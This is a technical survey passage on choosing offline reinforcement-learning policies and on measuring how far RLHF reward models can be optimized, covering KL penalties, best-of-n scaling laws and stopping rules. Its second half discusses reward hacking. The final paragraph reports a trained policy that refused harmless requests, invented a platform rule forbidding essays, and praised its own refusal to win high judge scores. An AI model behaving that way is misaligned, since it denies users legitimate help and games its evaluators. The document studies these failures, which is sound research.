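Suppose a policy takes action A in the first state, which earns 1 and leads to a second state. There it takes action B, which ends the episode with an average recorded reward of 5. With $\gamma=0.9$ and all values starting at 0, the first round gives A a value of 1 and B a value of 5. The second round raises A to $1+0.9\times5=5.5$, which is correct. If the data had no examples of B in the second state, the network's value for B would be a guess. A guess of 20 would give A a value of 19, and the data would contain no reward for B to check it against.

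Paine, Paduraru and colleagues (2020), in *Hyperparameter Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, ran an early large test of FQE. They used three algorithms:

- behavior cloning, which imitates the recorded actions
- critic regularized regression, which imitates them but prefers actions with high estimated values
- D4PG, which maximizes the estimated values with nothing to keep it near the data

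The study trained 256 policies with different settings on each of ten simulated tasks. It ran every policy for 100 episodes to find its true value, then checked how well various offline statistics ranked the policies.

The estimates from training were too high on all ten tasks, and D4PG's were the worst. On the simulated humanoid tasks, D4PG's policies appeared to be the best but were actually the worst. FQE reduced the overestimates and ranked the policies better. For the two imitation-based algorithms, its rank correlation with true value (1 means the same order, 0 means no relation) was above 0.9 on most tasks. But for D4PG on the humanoid tasks it was still quite low, and so was the correlation across all three algorithms together.

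The best statistic was the average FQE value at the starting states. Averaging over all recorded states did slightly worse. A score based on the gap between successful and ordinary trajectories also did worse, even though Paine and colleagues picked its success threshold with hindsight. The average prediction error did badly, perhaps because it measures the value function's quality more than the policy's.

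They conclude that offline selection is feasible if the algorithm keeps policies close to the data. This is less encouraging for choosing a pessimism level, because the three algorithms range roughly from strong pessimism to none, and ranking across that range failed on the hardest tasks. *When is Offline Policy Selection Sample Efficient for Reinforcement Learning?* also shows that FQE estimates correlate poorly with the true performance of policies trained with Conservative Q-Learning.

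### The best lower confidence limit

FQE gives one number per policy and no indication of its reliability. Yang, Qi and colleagues (2021), in *Pessimistic Model Selection for Offline Deep Reinforcement Learning*, apply the lower confidence bound rule to whole policies. They split the data into $m$ chunks, train each candidate on the first chunk and evaluate it on the second, then train on the first two and evaluate on the third, and so on. Each evaluation starts from the candidate's predicted value and corrects it by the prediction errors on the new chunk, weighted by how often the policy would visit each state and action. The method selects the candidate with the highest value of

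$$\hat V-z\,\sqrt{\frac{m}{m-1}}\;\frac{\hat\sigma}{\sqrt N},$$

where $\hat V$ combines the evaluations, $\hat\sigma$ measures their noise and $N$ is the number of recorded transitions. The multiplier $z$ follows from an accepted failure rate $\delta$ and is 2.58 at $\delta=0.01$.

Suppose one candidate has an estimate of 10 with a standard error of 1, and another has an estimate of 9 with a standard error of 0.4. At $\delta=0.01$ their lower limits are 7.4 and 8.0, so the method picks the second. At $\delta=0.2$ the limits are 8.7 and 8.5, so it picks the first. The designers now choose δ instead of α, which is an improvement because δ has a meaning that doesn't depend on the scale of the rewards.

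Yang and colleagues used $\delta=0.01$ and 20 chunks in all their experiments. In six test environments, with 70 candidates for each algorithm, the policies their method ranked in the top tenth had much lower regret than the candidates as a whole. In a separate comparison of 70 models on a navigation task, the method found the best one, while three standard estimators did not.

The formal guarantee is weaker. With enough data, the selected policy is worse than any other candidate by at most twice that candidate's error margin, with probability at least $1-L\delta$ for $L$ candidates. For 70 candidates and $\delta=0.01$, this lower bound is only 30%. Raising it to 95% would require $z\approx3.4$.

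The guarantee also requires every candidate to approach the optimal policy as the data grow. Conservative Q-Learning with a fixed α can violate this requirement because its penalty doesn't fade with more data. Yang and colleagues offer a variant that allows for lasting bias, but its guarantee requires the candidates' biases to rise as their noise falls.

### A tournament between value functions

Zhang and Jiang (2021), in *Towards Hyperparameter-free Policy Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, try to remove all of the selector's settings. They use the fact that a Bellman update leaves the optimal Q-function unchanged, so a designer could measure how much the update changes each candidate's values and keep the candidate whose values change least.

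Noise in the data looks like error in the value function. If an action ends the episode and gives a reward of 0 or 1 with equal probability, the correct value is 0.5, but each record differs from it by 0.5, so even a perfect value function has an average squared error of 0.25. The noise also depends on the candidate's own predictions for the next state, so it can change the ranking of candidates.

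Averaging many similar records before comparing them would cancel the noise, but it requires a definition of "similar". Zhang and Jiang base theirs on the candidates' predictions. For each pair of candidates, they group the recorded state-action pairs so that each candidate's values are nearly constant within a group. They then average the targets in each group and compare the average with each candidate's prediction. In the coin-flip example the average is 0.5, so the correct candidate has an error of 0. A candidate's score is its worst error over all its pairings, and they select the candidate with the lowest score.

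One setting still has to be chosen, the rounding width, which determines which values count as nearly the same. Very fine rounding puts every record in its own group, so the noise returns, while coarse rounding groups different situations together. Zhang and Jiang try a range of widths and keep the one with the lowest error. In their tests, this did almost as well as the best fixed width chosen with hindsight.

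On Atari games, the tournament matched FQE using 50,000 transitions instead of a million. Picking the highest average Q-value worked as well on some tasks, such as Pong, but failed badly on others. On simulated robots with continuous actions, the tournament on its own couldn't consistently beat a random ranking, because the value functions from training were too poor. There Zhang and Jiang computed new values with several versions of FQE and used the tournament to choose among them. This did about as well as the best version, or better.

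Using the tournament to choose α could also rule out good policies, because Conservative Q-Learning deliberately moves its values away from their targets, and a candidate with a high α could lose for that reason alone. Zhang and Jiang got similar results with Conservative Q-Learning candidates, but these differed in network design, learning rate and training length, not in α. They also write that the selector will probably need some pessimism of its own where data coverage is seriously lacking, and they leave open how to add it.

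### Tuning with a learned model

In *Fully Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Fellows, Wibault and colleagues (2025) build a substitute for the simulator from the data. Their method, SOReL, trains several models of how the environment responds and learns a policy that does well on average across them. To tune the models, they use the *posterior information loss* $I$, the average KL divergence between the true environment and the learned models. For common types of model, this loss splits into the error of the average prediction and the disagreement between the models. They choose settings that make the total small and the two parts roughly equal, since a large error with little disagreement means the models are confidently wrong.

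They prove that the loss bounds the regret:

$$\text{regret}\;\le\;2R\,\max_\pi\sqrt{1-e^{-I_\pi/(1-\gamma)}},$$

where $R$ is the largest possible regret and $I_\pi$ is the loss on the states that policy $\pi$ visits. At $\gamma=0.99$ the bound says nothing once the loss exceeds about 0.003 nats, and guaranteeing a regret below 10% of $R$ takes a loss below 0.000025. Fellows and colleagues also measure the prediction error only on the recorded data, while the bound covers every policy, including those that leave the data. The loss is therefore better suited to comparing models than to promising a level of performance.

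SOReL tunes the policy's settings by running each candidate in the learned models and keeping the one with the highest median return. In five simulated environments with deliberately varied data, the average error of SOReL's value estimates was less than a quarter of FQE's. A second method, TOReL, ranks policies from other algorithms by the same scores. It matched or outperformed a tuning method that needs many trials in the real environment.

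Choosing the median sets a level of pessimism. Suppose five models predict returns of 100, 90, 80, 40 and 10 for one policy, and 75, 72, 70, 68 and 65 for another. The medians are 80 and 70, which favors the first policy, but the 25th percentiles are 40 and 68, which favors the second. Fellows and colleagues acknowledge that lower quantiles are also valid and correspond to other levels of conservatism. They chose the median partly because it avoids excessive caution. They add that with little data, the policy still needs a pessimistic prior or penalty, and the value estimates will be biased.

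### Bus holding in Chengdu

A bus that falls behind meets more waiting passengers and falls further behind, until the next bus catches up. Operators can prevent this bunching by holding a bus briefly at a stop. In *From Observation to Intervention*, Shen, Bi and colleagues (2026) train holding policies for a 43-stop loop route in Chengdu, using records in which no bus was held. They treat an unusually slow trip between two stops as if the bus had been held and then traveled normally.

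They trained policies with many settings on the same data and ranked them by their average estimated value at the end of training, a simple method that favors optimistic estimates elsewhere. They then ran every policy for 100 simulated mornings. The rank correlation between estimated and simulated performance was 0.67. The table compares the best policy with the five that had the highest estimates.

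| Policy | Variation in time between buses (seconds) | Average hold (seconds) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Best in simulation | 96 | 28 |
| Ranked 1st offline | 125 | 15 |
| Ranked 2nd | 111 | 18 |
| Ranked 3rd | 117 | 17 |
| Ranked 4th | 98 | 28 |
| Ranked 5th | 113 | 44 |

The fourth policy nearly matched the best one, but choosing the policy with the top estimate would have produced the least regular service of the five. Shen and colleagues suggest running all five on the real route and keeping the one that works best.

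The correlation may come mostly from the estimates identifying failed policies. The policies formed two clusters, which the estimates separated well, and those in one cluster had learned nothing useful. If a third of the policies were in that cluster and the order within each cluster were random, the rank correlation would still be 0.67.

All the value estimates were too low, whereas such estimates are usually too high. Shen and colleagues think this is because buses without holding bunch together, so the records mostly cover situations with low rewards. Their algorithm has no conservatism coefficient. The pessimism came from the data, and records of a well-run route might not produce it. For ranking, the size of the error matters less than whether it is similar for all candidates. In Paine and colleagues' tests the error varied, and the least pessimistic algorithm had the largest overestimates.

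The study still relied on simulation. Shen and colleagues generated the training records with a simulator fitted to real GPS data, and for their main results they tuned the settings in that simulator, including the one that scales the artificial holds.

### A sweep without reported results

Sharifullin, Gorshkov and Clay (2026) varied α in *Offline RL for Adaptive Policy Retrieval in Prior Authorization*. Prior authorization is an insurer's advance approval of a medical procedure. Their system retrieves passages from coverage rules one at a time, up to 20, and decides when to stop. The reward is 1 for a correct decision and −1 for a wrong one, minus 0.1 for each passage retrieved. They trained Conservative Q-Learning with α at 0.1, 0.5 and 1.0, but they don't report results for each value, so readers can't tell whether α mattered.

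Conservative Q-Learning made the right decision in 92% of cases but retrieved all 20 passages every time. Sharifullin and colleagues explain that its penalty suppresses stopping because stopping is rare in the data, occurring only once per recorded episode. Plain imitation matched both results. A method trained on comparisons between better and worse episodes also reached 92%, but with 10.6 steps.

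This form of caution moved the policy away from the data. The recorded episodes averaged about four steps, so if each ended with a stop, about a quarter of recorded actions were stops. A policy that always takes the most common kind of action never stops, although every recorded episode did. It ends up with 20 passages, which never happens in the data.

Sharifullin and colleagues also computed FQE estimates for four policies from different algorithms. The estimates were too low (−2.22 for Conservative Q-Learning, against −1.06 in their simulator), but the policies ranked in nearly the same order as in the simulator. They could have used FQE to compare the three values of α too, though ranking four policies that behave so differently is an easy test of the method.

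### The regress of validation

FQE needs a network size, a learning rate and a training length. Paine and colleagues used the defaults from existing code and called the choice an open problem. *Hyperparameter Selection Methods for Fitted Q-Evaluation with Error Guarantee* (2022) points out that tuning these settings requires another selection method, and that there is no apparent reason this should be easier than the original problem. Every selector also has a pessimism level, even if nobody set it deliberately.

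| Selector | Main settings left to choose | Its own pessimism |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FQE | Network and training settings | None, since the highest estimate wins |
| Pessimistic model selection | δ and the number of chunks | Set by δ |
| Zhang and Jiang's tournament | Almost none in its basic form | None, so it needs broad data |
| SOReL | Prior and quantile | The median |

One reason for optimism is that each level has fewer options to compare than the one before. Training searches an enormous number of policies, a selector compares perhaps 70, and someone tuning the selector might compare four versions of it. The optimizer's curse is weaker with fewer options, so a poor choice of δ, the accepted failure rate, may do less harm than a poor choice of α. Some settings also don't need validation. For example, δ partly expresses how much risk the designers will tolerate, which they can decide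 without data.

But every level uses the same records. If nobody ever took an action in some state, FQE has to guess the action's value there, and a method that tunes FQE can't check the guess. Adding levels can reduce errors due to noise, but it can't reveal what the data leave out.

The chain therefore ends either with an assumption about the missing actions or with a trial in the real world. The pessimistic methods assume that those actions are bad, while the tournament's theory assumes that the data cover everything important. Paine et al. and Shen et al. both propose a trial, but only of the few policies that rank highest offline. Testing five bus policies for a few mornings each is manageable. For a hospital, even five may be too many, and it would then have to rely on an assumption.

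### When the later task differs

All these selectors estimate how well a policy would perform on the task that produced the data. *Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examines policies that keep learning after deployment, sometimes on a different task. Each policy is trained using a learned model that predicts rewards $\hat r$ and estimates its uncertainty $u$. A common approach maximizes $\hat r-\alpha u$, which fixes the balance between reward and uncertainty in advance. The researchers instead trained a range of policies, from one that maximized predicted reward to one that minimized uncertainty.

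The most pessimistic policy did best when the later task matched the data, but the most optimistic one did best when the dynamics and rewards changed. The same reversal appeared in four controlled settings with different tasks and data quality. This is probably because optimistic policies explore beyond the recorded situations, which helps only if the old data no longer describe the task well. The earlier argument that optimism has no benefit with a fixed dataset doesn't apply here, because these policies collect new data.

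So the designers can't choose the right α until they know the later task, and even a perfect offline selector would choose the level that suits the old task. They could tune α on the new task, but each value requires training a policy and then adapting it online. The proposed alternative keeps a pool of policies with different levels of pessimism. During deployment, a simple learning rule selects a policy based on the current state, then uses the reward to update both how it selects and the chosen policy. On standard robot-control benchmarks, this method had the best average performance on both familiar and new tasks.

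Using the pool postpones the choice of pessimism level until real outcomes can guide it. This suits systems that can tolerate some bad early choices, since the rule can only evaluate a policy by trying it.

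## Measuring how far a reward model can be optimized

Designers who train a language model can generate as many new answers as they like, so they don't have the hospital's problem of missing outcomes, but they lack a trustworthy score for those answers. They usually rely on a reward model and train the policy toward answers that it scores highly. To see how far this can go before it does harm, several research groups have used a larger model in place of human judges, because they can query it without limit. In most of these experiments, the true score rises, peaks and then falls, while the reward model's score keeps rising. The KL penalty mainly determines how far along this curve the policy gets.

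### The KL-penalized objective and its optimum

For a given prompt, training looks for the policy $\pi$ that maximizes

$$\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi}\bigl[\hat r(y)\bigr]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\Vert\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}),$$

where $\hat r(y)$ is the reward model's score for answer $y$. The solution has a simple form. Define

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{\hat r(y)/\beta}}{Z},\qquad Z=\sum_{y}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{\hat r(y)/\beta}.$$

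Taking logarithms gives $\hat r(y)=\beta\ln\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}+\beta\ln Z$. Substituting this into the objective turns it into

$$\beta\ln Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\Vert\,\pi^*).$$

The first term doesn't depend on $\pi$, and the second is zero when $\pi=\pi^*$ and negative otherwise, so $\pi^*$ is the best policy. If one answer scores $\beta$ higher than another, its probability relative to the other grows by a factor of $e$ (about 2.7).

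For a real language model, $Z$ is a sum over every possible answer, so training can only approach $\pi^*$ by small steps. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the usual implementation, in which the score arrives once, at the end of the answer, while the penalty applies to each token (the word or piece of a word that the model writes at each step). The penalty is $\beta$ times the difference between the token's log-probabilities under the trained policy and the reference policy. If training raised a token's probability from 30% to 90%, the penalty is $\beta\ln3\approx1.1\beta$. If training made the token less likely, the penalty is negative and adds to the score. Averaged over many answers, the total penalty per answer is $\beta$ times the KL divergence.

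*Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) uses the formula for $\pi^*$ to calculate how the true score changes with the penalty. In its example, only the first of three answers is good. The preference data include 1,000 comparisons between the first and second answers but only one between the first and third, and that one has a 27% chance of favoring the third. If it does, a reward model fitted fully to the data rates the third answer infinitely higher than the first.

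In a milder version, the reward model scores the three answers 1, 0 and 3, and the reference policy gives them probabilities of 20%, 79% and 1%. The true score is the probability of the first answer.

| $\beta$ | KL divergence (nats) | Average reward-model score | True score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Infinite | 0 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.32 | 0.75 | 0.35 |
| 0.8 | 0.64 | 1.03 | 0.36 |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 2.15 | 0.23 |
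| 0.2 | 4.6 | 3.00 | 0.001 |

At first the good answer gains at the expense of the common second answer. As $\beta$ falls further, the overrated third answer displaces both.

### A price and a budget

The coefficient $\beta$ sets the penalty per nat of KL divergence. Designers can instead limit the KL divergence directly and maximize the score within that limit. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) states the problem this way. The two versions have the same solutions, because every limit that constrains the policy corresponds to some value of $\beta$.

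A fixed penalty coefficient $\beta$ and a fixed divergence budget stop being equivalent when the scores are rescaled. Doubling all the scores in the example raises the divergence at $\beta=1$ from 0.32 to 2.5 nats and lowers the true score from 0.35 to 0.23. A budget of 0.32 nats would still select the same policy. Also, $\beta$ determines the divergence only if training runs to convergence, and a short run ends with a smaller divergence. So $\beta$ alone is not enough to tell where on the curve a policy has ended up.

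Neither version corrects the score. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out that with a smaller KL limit, the optimizer still maximizes the same wrong proxy, but over fewer policies.

### The gold-model experiment

Gao, Schulman and Hilton ran the founding experiment in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Tracing the curve with human judges would have taken too many judgements, so they used a gold reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. The gold model scored 100,000 pairs of answers, and the higher-scoring answer in each pair counted as the preferred one. They trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these comparisons and kept the other 10,000 for validation. They then optimized a policy against each proxy and scored the results with the gold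 model. They scaled the gold scores to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 under the initial policy.

They optimized with either reinforcement learning, mostly with $\beta=0$, or best-of-$n$ sampling, which involves no training. In best-of-$n$ sampling, the policy generates $n$ answers and the one with the highest proxy score is selected.

The divergence of best-of-$n$ sampling follows from $n$ alone. Let $u$ be an answer's percentile by proxy score, from 0 to 1. Single answers are spread evenly over the percentiles, while the best of $n$ has density $nu^{n-1}$. The average of $\ln u$ under this density is $-1/n$, so

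$$\mathrm{KL}=\int_0^1 nu^{n-1}\ln\bigl(nu^{n-1}\bigr)\,du=\ln n-\frac{n-1}{n}.$$

Ten draws cost 1.4 nats and 1,000 draws cost 5.9.

With $d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, two formulas fitted the gold scores well:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(a-b\,d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(a-b\ln d).$$

The coefficients $a$ and $b$ depend on both the proxy and the optimization method. Gao and colleagues chose the formulas by trying several, which normally makes a good fit weaker evidence. But they chose the best-of-$n$ formula when they had data only up to $n=1{,}000$, and it then correctly predicted the gold scores up to $n=60{,}000$, or about 10 nats. The formula for reinforcement learning was not tested in a comparable way. It also has an infinite slope at $d=0$, so Gao and colleagues doubt that it holds for very small divergences.

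The formulas describe averages over many prompts, and results on single prompts are much less regular. One prompt was a riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water. From 10 draws, a small proxy picked "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. From 100 draws, it picked a muddled description of a tornado, which it scored much higher than "A sponge" but which had a gold score of −0.34. From 30,000 draws, it picked an answer about potholes, which had a gold score of 0.55.

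If the proxy's errors were normally distributed and independent of quality, the gold score would rise more slowly than the proxy score, by the shrinkage factor from the Bayesian correction, but it would never fall. The decline must therefore have another cause, which Gao and colleagues think is mostly answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. For example, longer answers may have been better throughout the training data, so the proxy keeps rewarding length after it stops helping.

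### Locating the peak

The peak is where the slope is zero. For best-of-$n$ sampling the slope is $a-2bd$, so the peak is at

$$d=\frac{a}{2b},\qquad \mathrm{KL}=\frac{a^2}{4b^2},\qquad R=\frac{a^2}{4b}.$$

For reinforcement learning the slope is $a-b\ln d-b$, and the peak is at

$$d=e^{a/b-1},\qquad R=b\,d.$$

Take invented coefficients $a=1$ and $b=0.2$ for best-of-$n$ sampling. The peak is at $d=2.5$, or 6.25 nats. Solving $\ln n-(n-1)/n=6.25$ gives $n\approx1{,}400$.

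| Draws $n$ | KL divergence (nats) | Gold score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 1.4 | 0.90 |
| 60 | 3.1 | 1.14 |
| 1,400 | 6.2 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 1.16 |

The curve is flat near the top. Sixty draws achieve 91% of the highest possible gain with less than a twentieth of the computation that 1,400 draws require. If the curve has this shape, designers who are unsure where the peak lies therefore lose little by being too pessimistic and stopping well short of it.

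The location of the peak is more sensitive to the coefficients in reinforcement learning than in best-of-$n$ sampling, because in reinforcement learning $a/b$ appears in an exponent. With $a=1$, reducing $b$ from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak from 7.4 to 20 nats in reinforcement learning, but raises the divergence at the peak by only 56% in best-of-$n$ sampling. This makes it risky to extrapolate to the peak from the early part of a reinforcement learning run.

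### Reward-model size, data and policy size

With larger proxies, the peak came later and was higher. In the best-of-$n$ experiments, both coefficients changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the proxy's size. In reinforcement learning, one value of $a$ could serve for all sizes, and only $b$, which governs the decline, fell as the proxy grew. Designers could therefore test a few small reward models to predict the peak for a larger one.

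More data also helped, though less predictably. Below about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Above that, gold scores improved with more data, but Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for the coefficients. Training on 8,000 different comparisons raised the gold score substantially, but going over the same 2,000 four times didn't raise it at all.

Aouad and colleagues supply a candidate. They model the true scores of possible answers as independent normal draws with standard deviation $\sigma$, and suppose that a fraction $p$ of all answers suits any given prompt. For a policy that has learned from $M$ comparisons and has a KL budget of $K$, they prove that

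$$\text{gain}\;\le\;\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}.$$

The budget part comes from a general inequality, which here limits the gain to $K/t+t\sigma^2/2$ for every positive $t$. Minimizing over $t$ gives $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$, which is why the curves start out roughly proportional to $d$. The data part holds because $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ answers and give no information about the quality of the rest, so the policy can do no better than the best of about $2pM$ normal draws.

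They conclude that the budget should grow like $\ln(pM)$. A smaller budget wastes information, and a larger one risks overoptimization. Best-of-$n$ sampling uses about $\ln n-1$ nats, so $n$ should grow in proportion to the number of comparisons. The formula doesn't determine the budget's actual size, because nobody knows $p$ and their matching construction achieves only the gain corresponding to about $\sqrt M$ comparisons. Like the penalties in the offline theorems, it is more useful for relative sizes than absolute ones.

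The test of the formula used a gold model with 70 billion parameters, proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The highest gold score each proxy reached grew in line with $\sqrt{\ln M}$, with an $R^2$ of 0.97 to 0.99 with noiseless labels. For the smallest proxies, $\ln M$ fitted almost equally well, but $M$ and $\sqrt M$ fitted much worse. These fits test only the height of the peak, not the divergence at which it occurs.

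Gao and colleagues compared policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, the only two sizes they tested. The larger policy started from a better position and gained less, but both peaked at almost the same divergence, with nearly the same gap between proxy and gold scores. This surprised them, because a larger policy might be expected to find a proxy's weaknesses sooner.

Retraining the proxy during the run should also move the peak. If designers divide a distance $d$ into $k$ equal stages and collect fresh comparisons before each one, the reinforcement-learning formula predicts an extra gain of $b\,d\ln k$. This assumes the coefficients stay the same and the distances add up. Gao and colleagues expect it to fail when the stages become very short.

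### The KL penalty as early stopping

Gao and colleagues also varied $\beta$, using a policy and a proxy with 1.2 billion parameters each. Higher values made the divergence level off earlier. But when they plotted the gold score against the divergence, runs with different penalties followed the same curve, so adding a penalty had about the same effect as stopping a run without one sooner.

At a given divergence, the penalty did raise the proxy score. The derivation above predicts this, since $\pi^*$ has the highest proxy score of any policy at its divergence. The extra proxy score brought no measurable gain in gold score, though they caution that this result "could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters". PPO, the reinforcement-learning algorithm they used, also limits how far the policy moves in each update. That limit seemed to cause less overoptimization than an explicit penalty,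 and they don't know why.

If the penalty is equivalent to early stopping, stopping takes less compute. A single run without a penalty passes through the whole range of divergences, and designers can save the policy at intervals and choose among the saved versions afterwards. Comparing values of $\beta$ takes a separate run for each. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) compares the two methods on a model with 7 billion parameters, using an automatic detector of reward hacking to decide when to stop. With GPT-4 as the judge, the policy stopped early beat one trained to the end with a KL penalty.

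To reach a higher peak, a method must change the direction of training as well as the distance. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, argue that exploits often occur at sharp peaks of the proxy score, where a small change to the policy changes the score a lot. They penalize the size of the gradient to steer training toward flatter regions, and report better results than with a KL penalty. Penalizing disagreement among several reward models also changes the direction of training.

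### Two sweeps of β with opposite results

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, repeated the experiment with newer models. Their gold judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI. It graded answers from 0 to 9, and smaller models learned to predict its grades. In one test, the proxy was a 14-billion-parameter judge that graded without reasoning first, and the policy was Llama-3.1-8B. Training ended in reward hacking, with low grades from the gold judge, at every $\beta$ they tried (0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1).

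A large enough $\beta$ must prevent this, since an infinite $\beta$ prevents any change. The values in the sweep were probably too small. The training algorithm divides differences in score by the standard deviation among answers to the same prompt. At $\beta=0.1$, the formula for $\pi^*$ then implies that scoring one standard deviation higher than another answer multiplies an answer's probability relative to the other's by roughly $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. As the answers become more alike, the division also magnifies small differences between them. Higher values of $\beta$ might have kept the policy near its peak, or might have prevented the early gains too.

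Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, swept nearly the same range and found the opposite problem. They trained story-writing policies by online DPO, in which the policy writes two stories, a judge picks the better one, and training raises its probability relative to the other, with $\beta$ again controlling how strongly the policy is held to the reference. The gold judge rated policies on the Elo scale used in chess. The best rating was 357 at $\beta=0.1$ and 1,122 at $\beta=0.002$, the smallest value they tried. The divergences there were only about 0.06 and 0.9 nats, so these policies were probably still on the rising part of the curve.

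So $\beta=0.1$ was too weak to prevent reward hacking in one experiment and unnecessarily strict in the other. The experiments differ in algorithm, judge, task and length of training, and any of these could explain the discrepancy. A designer who copies $\beta$ from a published recipe implicitly assumes that all four match their own setup.

### Why KL can't be compared across methods

A KL budget doesn't transfer between methods either. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-$n$ sampling, both to reach its peak and to decline from it. The divergence of best-of-$n$ sampling grows only with the logarithm of $n$. In reinforcement learning, each update starts from the last one, and without a KL penalty the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps.

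KL divergence measures every change in the policy, whether or not it affects quality. Suppose training makes a model open every answer with a greeting that it used to write 1% of the time. This adds 4.6 nats of KL divergence, as much as picking the best of 270 answers, though the content may be no different. A targeted change can also do a lot of harm while adding little KL divergence. Gao and colleagues therefore advise against using KL divergence to compare how much optimization different algorithms have applied.

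The two methods looked more alike when the gold score was plotted against the proxy score instead, but the curves still didn't coincide. Reinforcement learning at first needed a larger rise in proxy score to reach the same gold score, but its gold score peaked higher.

The difference may come from how reinforcement learning reaches its policy rather than from the KL-penalized objective. Aouad and colleagues compared best-of-$n$ sampling with an approximation of $\pi^*$ computed by reweighting sampled answers, without training. The highest gold scores followed the same formula for both. In practice, designers have to measure the budget separately for each training method.

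### Finding the stopping point

To trace the curve for their own reward model, designers need a second judge that they trust and don't use in training. They save the policy at intervals, let the judge score its answers to prompts outside the training set, and keep the version with the highest score. In the example with $a=1$ and $b=0.2$, 60 and 1,400 draws differ by 0.11 standard deviations, so detecting the difference at two standard errors takes about 700 scored answers at each setting. Since the curve is so flat, a sensible rule is to stop at the smallest divergence whose score is within the noise of the best.

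Designers can calculate the stopping point for best-of-$n$ sampling. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, prove that as $n$ increases, the average true score either keeps moving in one direction or changes direction once. If it rises and then falls, it has only one peak, so designers can't settle on a lower one by mistake.

Their algorithm, HedgeTune, finds it from a sample of answers with both proxy and true scores. Let $r(u)$ be the average true score of answers at proxy percentile $u$. The average true score of best-of-$n$ sampling is $\int_0^1 r(u)\,nu^{n-1}du$, and setting its derivative to zero gives the condition

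$$\int_0^1 r(u)\,(1+n\ln u)\,u^{n-1}\,du=0.$$

The factor $1+n\ln u$ is positive only for roughly the top $1/n$ of answers. Drawing more answers stops helping when those top answers are no longer better than the others the method currently selects.

For example, let the true score of an answer at proxy percentile $u$ be $r(u)=u-u^{100}$. The proxy ranks answers almost perfectly up to about the 95th percentile, after which the true score drops to zero. If we pick the answer the proxy ranks highest out of $n$ draws, the average true score is $\frac{n}{n+1}-\frac{n}{n+100}$, which peaks at 0.82 when $n=10$. With 100 draws, the few bad answers at the very top of the ranking cancel all the benefit, and the average is 0.49, exactly the same as with one draw. With 1,000 draws it is 0.09.

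The main limitation is the need for true scores, which Khalaf and colleagues suggest getting once, from a stronger judge or a reward model too expensive for everyday use. The sample also has to be large compared with $n$, because 1,000 scored answers include only about one from the top 0.1%, the answers that matter most at $n=1{,}000$. In their realistic test, they trained small proxies on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons from a gold model, in some cases with 25% of the labels wrong. They could locate the peak in the true score where overoptimization occurred. Where the proxy disagreed with the gold model from the start, the best choice was the reference policy.

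They also study a softer version of best-of-$n$ sampling, which picks each of the $n$ answers with probability proportional to $e^{\hat r/\beta}$. At the best $\beta$, the covariance between the true score and the proxy percentile is zero among the selected answers. A similar rule holds for $\pi^*$, because the derivative of the average true score with respect to $1/\beta$ is the covariance between true and proxy scores under the current policy. Lowering $\beta$ therefore helps as long as the two scores are positively correlated among the policy's own answers. In the example with three answers, the covariance reaches zero at $\beta\approx0.82$. Designers can use this test to find the peak without training past it.

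### Trusting the second judge

Performance on held-out preference data, meaning comparisons not used to train the reward model, may not predict how well the model withstands optimization. Gao and colleagues found weak evidence that proxies with the same validation loss withstand it equally well, but newer results are less encouraging. Raychev and colleagues compared judges that reason before giving a verdict with judges that answer directly. The reasoning judges agreed more often with the gold judge on held-out pairs of stories, yet in seven of eight matched comparisons, training with the direct judges produced the better policy. One reasoning judge was also more useful at 79.2% accuracy than after further training had raised its accuracy to 82.3%.

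The held-out pairs came from human writers, but the judge had to rate the answers the policy had learned to write. Old comparisons can rule out a bad judge, but to rank good ones reliably, designers need new comparisons of the current policy's answers, preferably made by people.

The gold judge has the same weakness. In Raychev and colleagues' study, it agreed with 79% of readers' votes on held-out stories written by people, but nobody checked it against human readers on stories written by the policies. One of the highest-rated policies began 94% of its stories with the same line. When a different model compared the best policies from the two kinds of judge, the direct judges' policies won only 42 of 80 comparisons, which is consistent with no difference.

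Liu and colleagues found a more serious failure when they trained policies against reasoning judges that had learned from the gold judge's reasoning. The gold score kept rising instead of peaking and falling, and for the Llama policy it reached very high levels. By the stopping rule, training should have continued. But that policy had learned to refuse harmless requests, invent a usage rule that forbade them, and add a note praising its own refusal. Asked for an essay on habits that lead to success, it claimed that platform policy didn't allow it to write essays. The gold judge gave this response the highest grade, and rewriting the judge's instructions to warn against the trick didn't help.

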